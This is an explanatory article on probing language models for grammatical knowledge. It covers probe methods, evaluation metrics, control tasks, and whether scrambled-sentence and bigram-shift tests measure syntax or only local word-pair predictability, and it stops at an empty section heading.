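# Probing Language Models for Grammar: Subject-Verb Agreement, Word Order and the Problem with Scrambled Sentences

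## What does it mean to probe a language model for grammar?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers train it mostly by having it predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. Nobody gives it the rules of grammar, yet current models write well-formed sentences. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these models have learned something about grammar itself or only which words tend to follow which. One way to investigate is to use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside a language model to find out whether those numbers carry some property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

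Probing is older than today's language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors (one fixed list of numbers per word). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, places probing's most productive years between 2016 and 2019. It adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

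### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of other tokens. A hidden state is the list that one layer computes for one token. In a mid-sized model, it holds a few thousand numbers.

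Because the layers mix in context, a hidden state holds more than the identity of its word. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, give the example "The Met is closing soon". Here "Met" is a museum, though the same letters also spell the past tense of "meet", and a reader settles the matter from "the" and "is". If a classifier that receives only the hidden state of "Met" labels it a noun, the context has presumably left its mark there. (Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, read in both directions. In a model that reads only left to right, "is" comes too late to help.)

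To probe for a property of a whole sentence, researchers usually take the hidden state of the last token, often the full stop, because in a left-to-right model only that token's hidden state can draw on the entire sentence.

### Training and testing a linear probe

The language model itself stays frozen throughout, and training changes only the probe. To build a probe for grammaticality, a researcher collects sentences with the label 1 (grammatical) or 0 (ungrammatical), runs each through the model, saves a hidden state $h$ for each, and fits a classifier to the results. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use the logistic version:

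$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights that makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training sentences.

A mass-mean probe needs no search. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed it for telling true statements from false ones. The recipe is to average the hidden states of each class and subtract one average from the other:

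$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

Li and Kim (2026) apply this to grammar in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They first subtract from each hidden state the mean of the hidden states for the same token (for a full stop, the mean over full stops), so that the results do not reflect which token it is. They then count a sentence as grammatical when $\theta \cdot h$ is above zero.

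The logistic and mass-mean directions can differ. Suppose the hidden states also vary with sentence length, and the direction for length partly overlaps with the direction for grammaticality. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the overlap, because that classifies the training sentences better. The mass-mean direction still runs from the average of one class to the average of the other. Marks and Tegmark argue that the mass-mean direction is therefore a better guess at where the model represents the property, even when a tilted boundary would classify more accurately. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which like their work studies true and false statements, logistic probes were among the most accurate and mass-mean probes did reasonably well.

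Researchers judge either kind of probe by its accuracy on sentences outside its training set. From a dataset of 2,000 sentences, Li and Kim fit a probe on 1,600, test it on the other 400, and repeat this 100 times with new random draws. They also fit "null" probes on the same sentences with shuffled labels. They count a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly above that of the null probes and at least 5% higher.

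### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

Grammaticality is whether a sentence follows the rules of its language, however likely or sensible it is. Acceptability is how good the sentence sounds to speakers, which depends on grammar and on other things such as plausibility. String probability is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole sentence, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

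A sentence's grammaticality, its acceptability to speakers and its probability can easily differ. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" follows the rules of English syntax but is nonsense, and speakers' ratings of sentences reflect how plausible the meaning is as well as the grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where probability doesn't match grammaticality. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people mostly write about one moon. The paper also gives an example where probability doesn't match acceptability. "Cordelia went to the store" sounds perfectly good but is much less probable than "He went to the store", because few people are called Cordelia.

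Hu and colleagues explain such cases with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message $m$ and expresses it either grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$), so the probability of a string $s$ is

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

An improbable message lowers a sentence's probability, even if the sentence is well formed. To isolate the effect of grammar, a researcher therefore has to keep the message constant. The standard way to do this is with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair because they differ in more than one way.

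### Accuracy on pairs and AUC

Let $f(s)$ be any score for a sentence, whether a string probability or the output of a probe. Accuracy on pairs is the share of $N$ minimal pairs in which the grammatical sentence $s_i$ outscores its ungrammatical partner $s'_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(s_i) > f(s'_i)\big]$$

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, ignores the pairing. It compares each of the $n_+$ grammatical sentences (the set $G$) with each of the $n_-$ ungrammatical ones (the set $U$):

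$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{s \in G}\sum_{s' \in U}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[f(s) > f(s')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(s) = f(s')\big]\Big)$$

This is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, with ties counting half and 0.5 amounting to guessing. Some invented log probabilities make the difference plain:

| Message of the pair | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
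|---|---|---|
| Common | −10 | −12 |
| Less common | −20 | −22 |
| Rare | −30 | −32 |

The grammatical sentence scores higher in every pair, so accuracy is 100%. But a grammatical sentence scores higher in only six of the nine possible comparisons, because the rare grammatical sentence at −30 scores below the ungrammatical ones at −12 and −22, and the grammatical one at −20 scores below the ungrammatical one at −12. The AUC is therefore 0.67. With a hundred pairs spaced the same way, the AUC would fall to 0.505, barely above chance, while accuracy on pairs would still be 100%.

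Real models show a milder version of this. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B got about 80% of minimal pairs right, but no AUC exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency. Leivada and colleagues had argued that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that overlap is to be expected when messages vary so much. That seems right as a defence of minimal pairs. It also makes AUC the more interesting test of a probe, because if a model represents grammaticality separately from the message, a score taken from its hidden states should do better on unpaired sentences than string probability does.

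### What a good score might support

Suppose a probe labels 95% of new sentences correctly. One might conclude that the hidden states contain information that predicts the label, that this information is grammatical, or that the model uses it to predict words. Each conclusion is stronger than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

The claim that a model's representation contains grammatical information is weak, since the sentence itself contains everything needed to judge its grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden representation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe would then have learned the grammar. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, though they test only whether the information is linearly decodable, so their failure does not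 prove that it is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses this distinction and describes one non-linear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

A common baseline is the same network with random, untrained weights. Critics of probing had noticed that probes often score about as well on such networks as on trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trace much of this to test items that also appear in the training data. They took a dataset for dividing sentences into phrases and removed the items that a probe could solve by remembering a single label. A linear probe's accuracy then fell by 12% on trained BERT and by 25% on the random version.

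Even when a probe's success clearly depends on the model's trained weights, the information it uses may not be grammatical. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may be recognising individual words instead. "The" is always an article, so a probe can label it correctly by recognising the word alone. Whole sentences offer other surface cues, such as length and n-gram statistics (how often short sequences of neighbouring words occur in text). Test sentences in which the cue and the grammar point to different labels can rule out these explanations, while higher accuracy on the same kind of data cannot.

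A probe score cannot show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe afterwards, on saved hidden states, and Belinkov notes that this procedure does not take the model's original task into account. Researchers can test for use with an intervention, in which they change a hidden state and observe whether the model's output changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states in LLaMA-2-13B along a probe's direction to make the model treat false statements as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for real truths. With training statements about cities, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77, although the probes classified the test statements about equally well.

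Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap inside a single truth probe on the model Gemma-2-9B. They split the hidden states into thousands of component features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that mainly the probe was sensitive to flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Neither experiment concerns grammar, but the same reasoning applies to grammar probes.

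### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's own contribution was a way to measure memorising. A control task keeps the inputs of the real task and replaces its labels with arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The only way to do well is to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. These are their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

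| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are indistinguishable on the real task, but the large network could have reached most of its score by memorising, and the linear probe's 71.2 is also high. Selectivity is still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track when grammatical and other information becomes decodable during a model's training.

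*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that random labels isolate the probe's own ability. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can memorise random labels more easily when word identity is easy to recover from the hidden state, so its control score partly reflects the hidden state. Consistent with this, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because it is closer to the words themselves.

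Control tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend them to properties of sentences, such as grammaticality. A probe can memorise a random label for a word and reuse it when the word appears in the test set. Most test sentences do not appear in training, so memorising a random label for each training sentence would not help. Li and Kim shuffle the labels to measure what a probe scores by chance, but a probe that relied entirely on sentence length could still beat that chance score.

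A better control ties the arbitrary labels to the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a probe could predict a state's label from its position in the chain. One of the paper's controls assigns a single random label to all states at a position, and selectivity is the probe's AUC minus the control probe's. A control for a grammar probe could assign random labels by length or by particular word pairs.

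### What scrambled sentences are for

A scrambled sentence is one whose words a researcher has put in random order, either across the whole sentence or within a short window. The original is the sentence before scrambling. Scrambling is easy, doesn't require a linguist, and usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, so researchers have used it for several purposes that are easy to confuse.

Scrambled sentences can supply negative examples for a probe. Wang, Qiu and colleagues shuffle five neighbouring tokens, turning "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?", and label the result ungrammatical. They make other negative examples by inserting or deleting random tokens. This kind of experiment tests whether a probe can distinguish damaged sentences from intact ones using the model's hidden states, and the probe can use any trace of the damage to do so.

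Researchers can also train a comparison model on scrambled text, either from scratch or by further training an existing model, to find out how much a model can learn without normal word order. Mitchell and Bowers in 2020 and Kallini and colleagues in 2024 studied how models learn unnatural word orders. If the comparison model matches an ordinary one on a test of syntax, passing that test does not require normal word order in training.

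Researchers can also scramble only the test input, to see whether a trained model needs word order for a particular task. The result may differ from a probe's. For example, a probe could perfectly distinguish scrambled from intact sentences using the model's hidden states, even if scrambling the sentences didn't change the model's answers to questions about them.

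## What can a probe use to tell a scrambled sentence from an intact one?

If a probe separates scrambled sentences from intact ones, the model's hidden states for the two must differ in some consistent way. Scrambling usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, but it also puts words next to each other that are rarely adjacent in ordinary writing. A probe could do well by detecting these unusual pairings alone, so the difference it finds may not be syntax.

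A word's local predictability is how well its immediate neighbours predict it. The case against scrambled sentences as evidence of syntax needs three premises. Scrambling lowers local predictability in nearly every sentence. Hidden states carry information about local predictability. And training a probe rewards any direction in the hidden states that predicts the labels, whatever property lies behind it. So a probe should score well on a model that has learned which words tend to be neighbours and no syntax whatever. It should also score well on a model that has learned syntax. Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

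$$\frac{P(\text{syntax}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{local}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{syntax})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{local})}\times\frac{P(\text{syntax})}{P(\text{local})}$$

Here "local" is the hypothesis that the hidden states carry local predictability but no syntax. If a high score is about equally likely under both hypotheses, the middle fraction is close to 1 and the score should hardly change anyone's mind.

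The second premise is the most open to doubt. Any model that predicts words well must have learned which words tend to follow which, and it predicts each next word from the hidden state just before it. But the hidden state of the last token, where Wang and colleagues place their probes, may not still reflect an odd word pair from ten words earlier. It would take an experiment to find out whether a probe can recover the probability of the whole string from that one hidden state. Probes that average the hidden states of all the tokens avoid this difficulty, because the average includes the hidden states of the odd pair.

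A good score shows that a probe detects syntax only if several other conditions hold. A system that uses only n-gram statistics should fail on the same sentences. The probe should still succeed when the word pairs created by scrambling are as common as the ones they replace. It should classify unusual but grammatical orders, such as "Never had she seen it", as intact. Because scrambling damages a sentence's meaning as well as its grammar, the probe should also accept grammatical nonsense. Even a score too high for word pairs to explain could depend on four- or five-word sequences or on how plausible the sentence's meaning is.

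*Word Ordering Without Syntax* (2016) provides direct evidence that local predictability carries a lot of information about word order. It tested models on restoring shuffled sentences to their original order, a task for which earlier researchers had argued that syntactic structure was important or even necessary. An n-gram model with a simple heuristic did well. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads one word at a time, beat a leading syntactic system by 11.5 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely the output matches the original. The LSTM may have learned some syntax on its own, so the n-gram result is better evidence for the role of local predictability. Restoring a sentence is also much harder than the probe's task, because ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders and a probe only has to classify one of them as intact or scrambled.

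### Counting broken adjacencies

An adjacency here means two neighbouring words in their order. In the sentence "My sister said the key to both cabinets is still lost", shuffling the five words "the key to both cabinets" can break up to six adjacencies: four among the five words and one at each edge ("said the" and "cabinets is").

Each of the six has a one in five chance of surviving. For a pair inside the window, such as "key to", imagine gluing the two words together. That leaves four items, which have 4! = 24 orders, out of 5! = 120 orders for the five separate words, and 24/120 is 1/5. At the left edge, "said the" survives only if "the" lands in the first of the five places, which also has a probability of 1/5, and the right edge works the same way. On average, then, 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 adjacencies survive and 4.8 break. (This includes the one shuffle in 120 that changes nothing. Without it,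 the average is 4.84.) For a window of $k$ different words, the expected number of broken adjacencies is

$$(k+1)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)=k-\frac{1}{k}$$

or a little under one per shuffled word, so a researcher can grade the damage by changing the size of the window.

One possible result is "My sister said cabinets the key both to is still lost", which keeps one adjacency ("the key") and breaks the other five. The shuffled question from Wang and colleagues, "you reading Spencer Have been?", also keeps one ("reading Spencer") and breaks five, if the start of the sentence counts as a neighbour. Its new pair "Have been" is very common, so breaking an adjacency does not always create an unusual one.

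Swapping two adjacent words does less damage. Turning "the key to both" into "the to key both" breaks the word pairs "the key", "key to" and "to both". Any such swap away from the ends of a sentence breaks three pairs, the swapped pair and the pairs on either side of it.

Changing "is" to "are" gives "My sister said the key to both cabinets are still lost". This replaces only two word pairs, "cabinets is" and "is still", with "cabinets are" and "are still", which are both ordinary English. "Cabinets are" is probably more common than "cabinets is", because a plural noun directly before a verb is usually its subject. The real subject, "key", is four words before the verb, so no word pair contains both. Anyone who judged the two sentences by their word pairs would probably choose the ungrammatical one.

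### How far would word pairs alone get?

A bigram score adds up the log probability of each word given the one before it:

$$b(s)=\sum_i \log P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})$$

Log probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a string that scores 3 nats lower is about 20 times less probable. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose each broken adjacency lowers a sentence's score by 3 nats on average. Suppose also that scores vary for reasons unrelated to scrambling, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 nats among both the intact and the scrambled sentences.

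Shuffling five words then lowers the average score by 4.8 × 3 = 14.4 nats. The difference between a random intact sentence and a random scrambled one has a mean of 14.4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2+8^2}\approx 11.3$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{14.4}{11.3}\right)\approx 0.90$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The number of broken adjacencies varies from shuffle to shuffle, and allowing for that brings the figure down to 0.89.) The same calculation gives these results for the other changes:

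| Change | Adjacencies altered | Assumed cost in nats | AUC of the bigram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words shuffled | 4.8 on average | 14.4 | 0.90 |
| Two neighbours swapped | 3 | 9 | 0.79 |
| "is" to "are", new pairs equally common | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "is" to "are", new pairs commoner by 3 nats in total | 2 | −3 | 0.40 |

A system that does not represent subjects, verbs or phrases distinguishes scrambled sentences from intact ones with an AUC of 0.90, but it does no better than chance on subject-verb agreement after an attractor.

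Real n-gram models behave much like this on agreement. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used *BLiMP*, their benchmark of 67 sets of English minimal pairs, to test a model that predicts each word from the previous four, using statistics from 3.1 billion tokens. It gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 60.3% of the subject-verb agreement pairs, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy fell considerably when an attractor stood between subject and verb. Distance alone also reduced accuracy. The model was good at choosing "Ron saw that man" over "Ron saw that men", but inserting an adjective ("that nice man") lowered its accuracy by 35 points on average, to near chance.

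Only some agreement sentences have this advantage. In "The key are lost", the subject is next to the verb, so a probe can detect the error from the rare word pair "key are", just as it can detect scrambling from a rare pair.

### The bigram-shift task

Adjacent swaps became a standard probing task with *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). The paper presented ten tasks for testing sentence embeddings (single lists of numbers that stand for whole sentences). One of them, bigram shift, used sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. Half were left intact, and the other half had two random neighbouring words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" The task had 100,000 sentences for training the probe and 10,000 for testing it.

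Conneau and colleagues classed bigram shift as syntactic because it tests whether an encoder is sensitive to legal word orders. They also wanted their tasks to control for cues such as sentence length and individual words, and on bigram shift they succeeded. A classifier given only the sentence's length scored 50.6%, one given only its individual words scored 49.5%, and one given the average of its word vectors scored 50.8%. But a simple classifier given word pairs scored 63.8% because, they wrote, it "can easily detect unlikely bigrams".

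Conneau and colleagues used a control in another of their ten tasks that would have dealt with this. That task replaces a random noun or verb in a sentence with another, and the probe has to detect whether the sentence has changed. They chose each replacement so that its pairs with the neighbouring words were about as frequent as the original pairs. The word-pair classifier's accuracy fell to 39.9%, below chance. The equivalent for bigram shift would be to keep only swaps whose three new word pairs are about as common as the three they replace.

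Some items in the task might well pass such a filter. In "What you are doing out there?", the new pairs are "What you", "you are" and "are doing", all of them ordinary. The same words in the same order would even be fine within a longer sentence ("What you are doing out there is dangerous"). The question is wrong because a direct question needs the verb before the subject, which is a fact about syntax. So bigram shift probably mixes items that need some grammar with items that need none, and an overall score does not show which of them a probe got right.

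The results from 2018 support the same conclusion. People judged 98.0% of a sample of the sentences correctly, by majority vote. A network trained to translate English into French got 73.7%, and the same network with random weights got 70.6%. Most of the trained network's score must therefore come from the word vectors fed into it and from what the probe learned from 100,000 labelled sentences. The same type of network trained to write out parse trees (diagrams of a sentence's grammatical structure) got 82.1%. This is the best sign in these results that syntax helps with the task, but it does not show that the task requires syntax.

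BERT, a model from 2018, did better still. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed the hidden state of the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, averaged the hidden states of the other tokens instead. Both used the version of BERT with 12 layers, and these are their accuracies in per cent:

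| Layer | Start marker (Jawahar and colleagues) | Average of tokens (Mohebbi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 57 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 72 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 84 |
| 6 | 82.9 | 90 |
| 9 | 87.0 | 91 |
| 12 | 86.4 | 89 |

These scores are far above the word-pair classifier's 63.8%, but they don't establish that the probe relies on syntax. The word-pair classifier was weak because it had only the 100,000 training sentences from which to learn which pairs are normal, and many good pairs in the test sentences would have been new to it. BERT was trained on vastly more text and can use the whole sentence to estimate how well a word fits. Better information about which words belong together would raise the score whether or not it involved syntax.

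Jawahar and colleagues also ran the test on BERT with random weights, which scored about 50% at every layer. The signal in the start marker therefore comes from training, but it could reflect either syntax or local predictability, since a model has to learn both from text.

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT captures syntax in its middle layers. Bigram shift fits this conclusion less well than the other two tasks in their syntactic group. Accuracy on the depth of a sentence's parse tree peaked at layer 6, and accuracy on its main constituents peaked at layer 7 and had dropped by almost eight points at layer 12. Accuracy on bigram shift peaked at layer 9 and had dropped by less than one point at layer 12. This is closer to their results for the replaced-word task, where accuracy was still rising at the last layer. The similarity is weak evidence that bigram shift partly measures how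 well words fit their context.

### Which tokens give the swap away?

Mohebbi and colleagues investigated where in the sentence the signal comes from. For each token $i$ they computed an attribution score,

$$\text{Score}_i=\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}}\cdot h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the token's hidden state, $h_{\text{avg}}$ is the average that the classifier receives, and $y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A high score means that the token's hidden state pushes the classifier towards the right answer. The original dataset does not record which words had changed places, so they made new swaps in the intact test sentences.

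The swapped words themselves carried much of the signal. Their attribution scores rose sharply after the swap, and over the first few layers the scores matched the position of the swap increasingly closely. Intact sentences showed no such pattern. When Mohebbi and colleagues trained the classifier on a tenth of the data, it produced similar attributions, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one classifier. They also compared each token's hidden state before and after the swap. The hidden states of the swapped words changed the most, and the size of the change followed the probe's accuracy from layer to layer. Attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, changed mostly around the swapped pair, and the changes spread only slightly in higher layers.

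Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes the abnormality in the tokens that are out of place. This may also explain why the average of the tokens does better than the start marker in the early layers, before much of the information has reached the start marker. But the same pattern would appear whether the swapped words were merely unlikely in their context or had caused a syntactic analysis to fail. The changes in the hidden states are also hard to interpret, because the swapped words have new positions and new neighbours, so their hidden states would presumably change more than the rest anyway. A useful comparison would be swaps that leave the sentence grammatical, such as changing "She quickly left" to "She left quickly". If the hidden states changed just as much there, the change would not be a sign of abnormality.

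In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested how fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a specific task, affects linear probes for bigram shift, which they too call syntactic. They used three models. Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews lowered the probe's accuracy by 3.2 points in the upper half of BERT and by 4.9 in the upper half of RoBERTa, a close relative (averaging over tokens). Fine-tuning on acceptability judgments raised it by 1.5 and 1.7 points. Both tasks made the two models worse at predicting words, considerably so for sentiment and less so for acceptability. The drop in accuracy after sentiment training would make sense if the probe depended on predictability, but the rise after acceptability training is harder to explain that way. Mosbach and colleagues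 warn against reading such changes simply as linguistic knowledge gained or lost.

The task is still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which relates models' hidden states to brain scans, trains linear probes on bigram shift and lists it among the "higher-order" tasks. But spotting a rare word pair is not obviously higher-order, just as it is not obviously syntactic.

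### What if a model cannot see word order?

Some researchers draw conclusions about syntax from failure on the bigram-shift task. In *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025) trained three RoBERTa models from scratch in each of seven languages, including English, Basque, Hebrew and Turkish. In each language, two models received information about token positions, in different forms, and the third received none. (*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) examines an earlier English model without position information, alongside models trained on shuffled text.) Tatariya and colleagues then built a bigram-shift task for every language except Tamil, which yielded only 70 examples, and trained logistic probes on every layer. In most of these languages, the models without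 position information scored no better than 50%, which the researchers take as a clear indication that these models learn little syntax.

For this kind of model, however, the result follows from the architecture. RoBERTa reads in both directions, and without positions each token draws on the others according to what they are and not where they are. Let $X$ be the list of tokens, $f$ the computation up to some layer, and $P$ any reordering. Then

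$$f(PX)=P\,f(X)$$

Reordering the words reorders the hidden states and does nothing else to them. Their average stays exactly the same, and so does the hidden state of the start marker. A probe that reads either one receives identical numbers for "What are you doing out there?" and "What you are doing out there?", so it has to give both the same label. It would score 50% on such pairs no matter what the model had learned. Tatariya and colleagues themselves describe such a model as essentially a bag of words. (The proof does not cover models that read only from left to right. Their tokens can draw only on earlier ones, which gives away some of the order even without position information.)

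A model can also score 50% because its training has not converged. This probably explains the 50% scores of both Hebrew models with position information and one of the two English ones.

For English, it is still mostly sound to infer that a model blind to word order lacks syntax. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a system that ignores order cannot tell which animal is the subject. In other languages, word endings carry more of this information. On minimal pairs for agreement, the Basque model without positions did roughly as well as the Basque models with them, so a model can be blind to order and still handle part of a language's grammar. But when Tatariya and colleagues fine-tuned the Basque models to parse sentences, the one without positions scored about 40 points lower than the better of the other two.

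Even in English, a model can be sensitive to word order without representing syntax. A table of bigram probabilities can detect many swaps because it gives "are you" and "you are" different scores, but it contains nothing about subjects, clauses or phrases.

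## Which supposedly syntactic tests can be passed without syntax?

A non-syntactic baseline is a system that cannot represent sentence structure, such as a table of bigram probabilities. If a baseline like this passes a test of syntax, a language model's pass on the same test is not evidence that the model represents structure. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, argue that anyone who proposes a test of syntax has to show that such a baseline fails it, and that researchers often skip this step.

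If a baseline without syntax passes a test, the test does not require syntax, but the language model might still have used syntax to pass it. A baseline's failure rules out only the cues available to that baseline. A 4-gram model, for example, tracks at most four neighbouring words, and it can also fail because its training text never contained the words in the test.

### Priming with relative clauses

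Kodner and Gupta applied this reasoning to a test of relative clauses, such as "that the employee welcomed" in "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed". Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, had adapted the test from experiments on people. After reading many sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog", people come to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" more than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". Psychologists use this effect, called priming, to study which sentences people represent in similar ways.

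The test is behavioural. It uses the probabilities that a model gives to sentences, and there is no linear probe. Prasad and colleagues took 75 LSTMs and trained each one a little further on 20 sentences of one type. They then measured how much this lowered the surprisal (the negative log probability) of 50 new sentences. For test sentences of type $Y$ after priming with type $X$, the drop is

$$A(Y\mid X)=S_{\text{before}}(Y)-S_{\text{after }X}(Y)$$

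Sentences with a high surprisal at the start showed larger drops whatever the prime, so Prasad and colleagues subtracted the part that the starting surprisal predicted:

$$AE(Y\mid X)=A(Y\mid X)-\beta\,S_{\text{before}}(Y)$$

Here $\beta$ comes from a regression, and they measured the starting surprisal relative to its mean.

For all seven types of sentence in the test, priming with the same type had a larger effect than priming with other types. Different kinds of relative clause also primed one another more than they primed sentences joined by "and". Relative clauses all have a gap where a noun phrase is missing ("the employee welcomed" has no object), and no single word marks the gap in all of them. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs track abstract properties of sentences. As a precaution, they let the priming and test sentences share only function words and some modifiers,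 and used optional adjectives and adverbs to vary the word positions. Two other findings fit the conclusion less well. The effect weakened as the models' training text grew, and the researchers found no evidence that models with a stronger effect did better on agreement.

Kodner and Gupta ran two baselines on the same sentences. The first was a set of 20 n-gram models, which predict each word from at most three words before it. The second used the original LSTMs, trained on normal text, but scrambled the words of every priming sentence and left the test sentences intact. The table shows an example of each type and whether same-type priming was stronger.

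| Sentence type | Example | n-gram models | LSTMs with scrambled primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country | yes | yes |
| Object relative without "that" | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country | yes | yes |
| Passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country | no, reversed | yes |
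| Passive relative without "that was" | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country | yes | yes |
| Subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings | yes | yes |
| "And", same words as the object relative | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country | yes, but not significantly | yes |
| "And", same words as the subject relative | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings | yes | no |

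Each baseline showed the expected effect for six of the seven types, though the effects were smaller than in the original experiment, especially for the n-gram models. The LSTMs' larger effect might be the real sign of syntax, but Kodner and Gupta answer that Prasad and colleagues never said how large an effect had to be. Prasad and colleagues counted any significant difference as success, so the baselines' results would have supported the same conclusions.

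That seems right for the main result but not for the comparison between relative clauses and "and". The n-gram models showed that effect only after priming with "and", and the LSTMs with scrambled primes showed it only after priming with relative clauses, so neither baseline reproduces the whole pattern. Kodner and Gupta suggest that the original LSTMs combined word sequences with vocabulary similarity. This is plausible, but they did not build a baseline that combines the two.

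The second baseline is also not a system without syntax, because the LSTMs kept whatever they had learned from normal text. Only the primes lacked structure, and even a scrambled passive prime still contains "that", "was" and "by". Further training on those words makes them more probable in a new sentence, which may be why the full passive relative clause showed the largest relative difference of the seven.

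Kodner and Gupta also argue that LSTMs probably do not learn syntactic structure at all. Their baselines show only that this priming test cannot determine whether they do.

### Simple rules for minimal pairs

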